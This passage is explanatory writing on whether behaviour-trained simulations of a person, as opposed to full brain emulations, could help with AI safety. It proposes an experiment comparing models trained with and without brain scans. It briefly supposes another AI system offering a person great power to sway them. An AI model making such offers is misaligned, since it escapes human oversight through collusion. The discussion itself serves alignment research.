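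In 2023 the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, held a workshop on whether emulation could arrive soon enough to help with AI safety. Accepting a lower-fidelity copy could save both time and money. Developers could train a neural network on one person's writing, speech, decisions and brain recordings until it responded as that person would, instead of scanning a brain and simulating every neuron. This would need no connectome, could start with an existing language model, and wouldn't require the person's death.

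The result would be a simulation in the narrower sense, not an emulation, and it would lose much of what made emulation attractive for safety. The argument that a copy would have the person's values depends on reproducing the causes of her behaviour. A model trained only on the behaviour has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary. It may predict very well what she would do in everyday situations, but its training data would contain much less evidence about what she would do if another AI system offered her a great deal of power.

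Supporters can reply that brain recordings contain information that a diary doesn't. Two people might give the same answer for different reasons, and a recording might reveal the difference. Testing whether today's recordings contain enough of that information would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train one model on a volunteer's words and choices, train another on the same material plus brain scans, and compare how well the two predict the volunteer's decisions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. If the scans made no difference, the rough copy would be an ordinary AI imitation of a person, with the same alignment problems as other AI.
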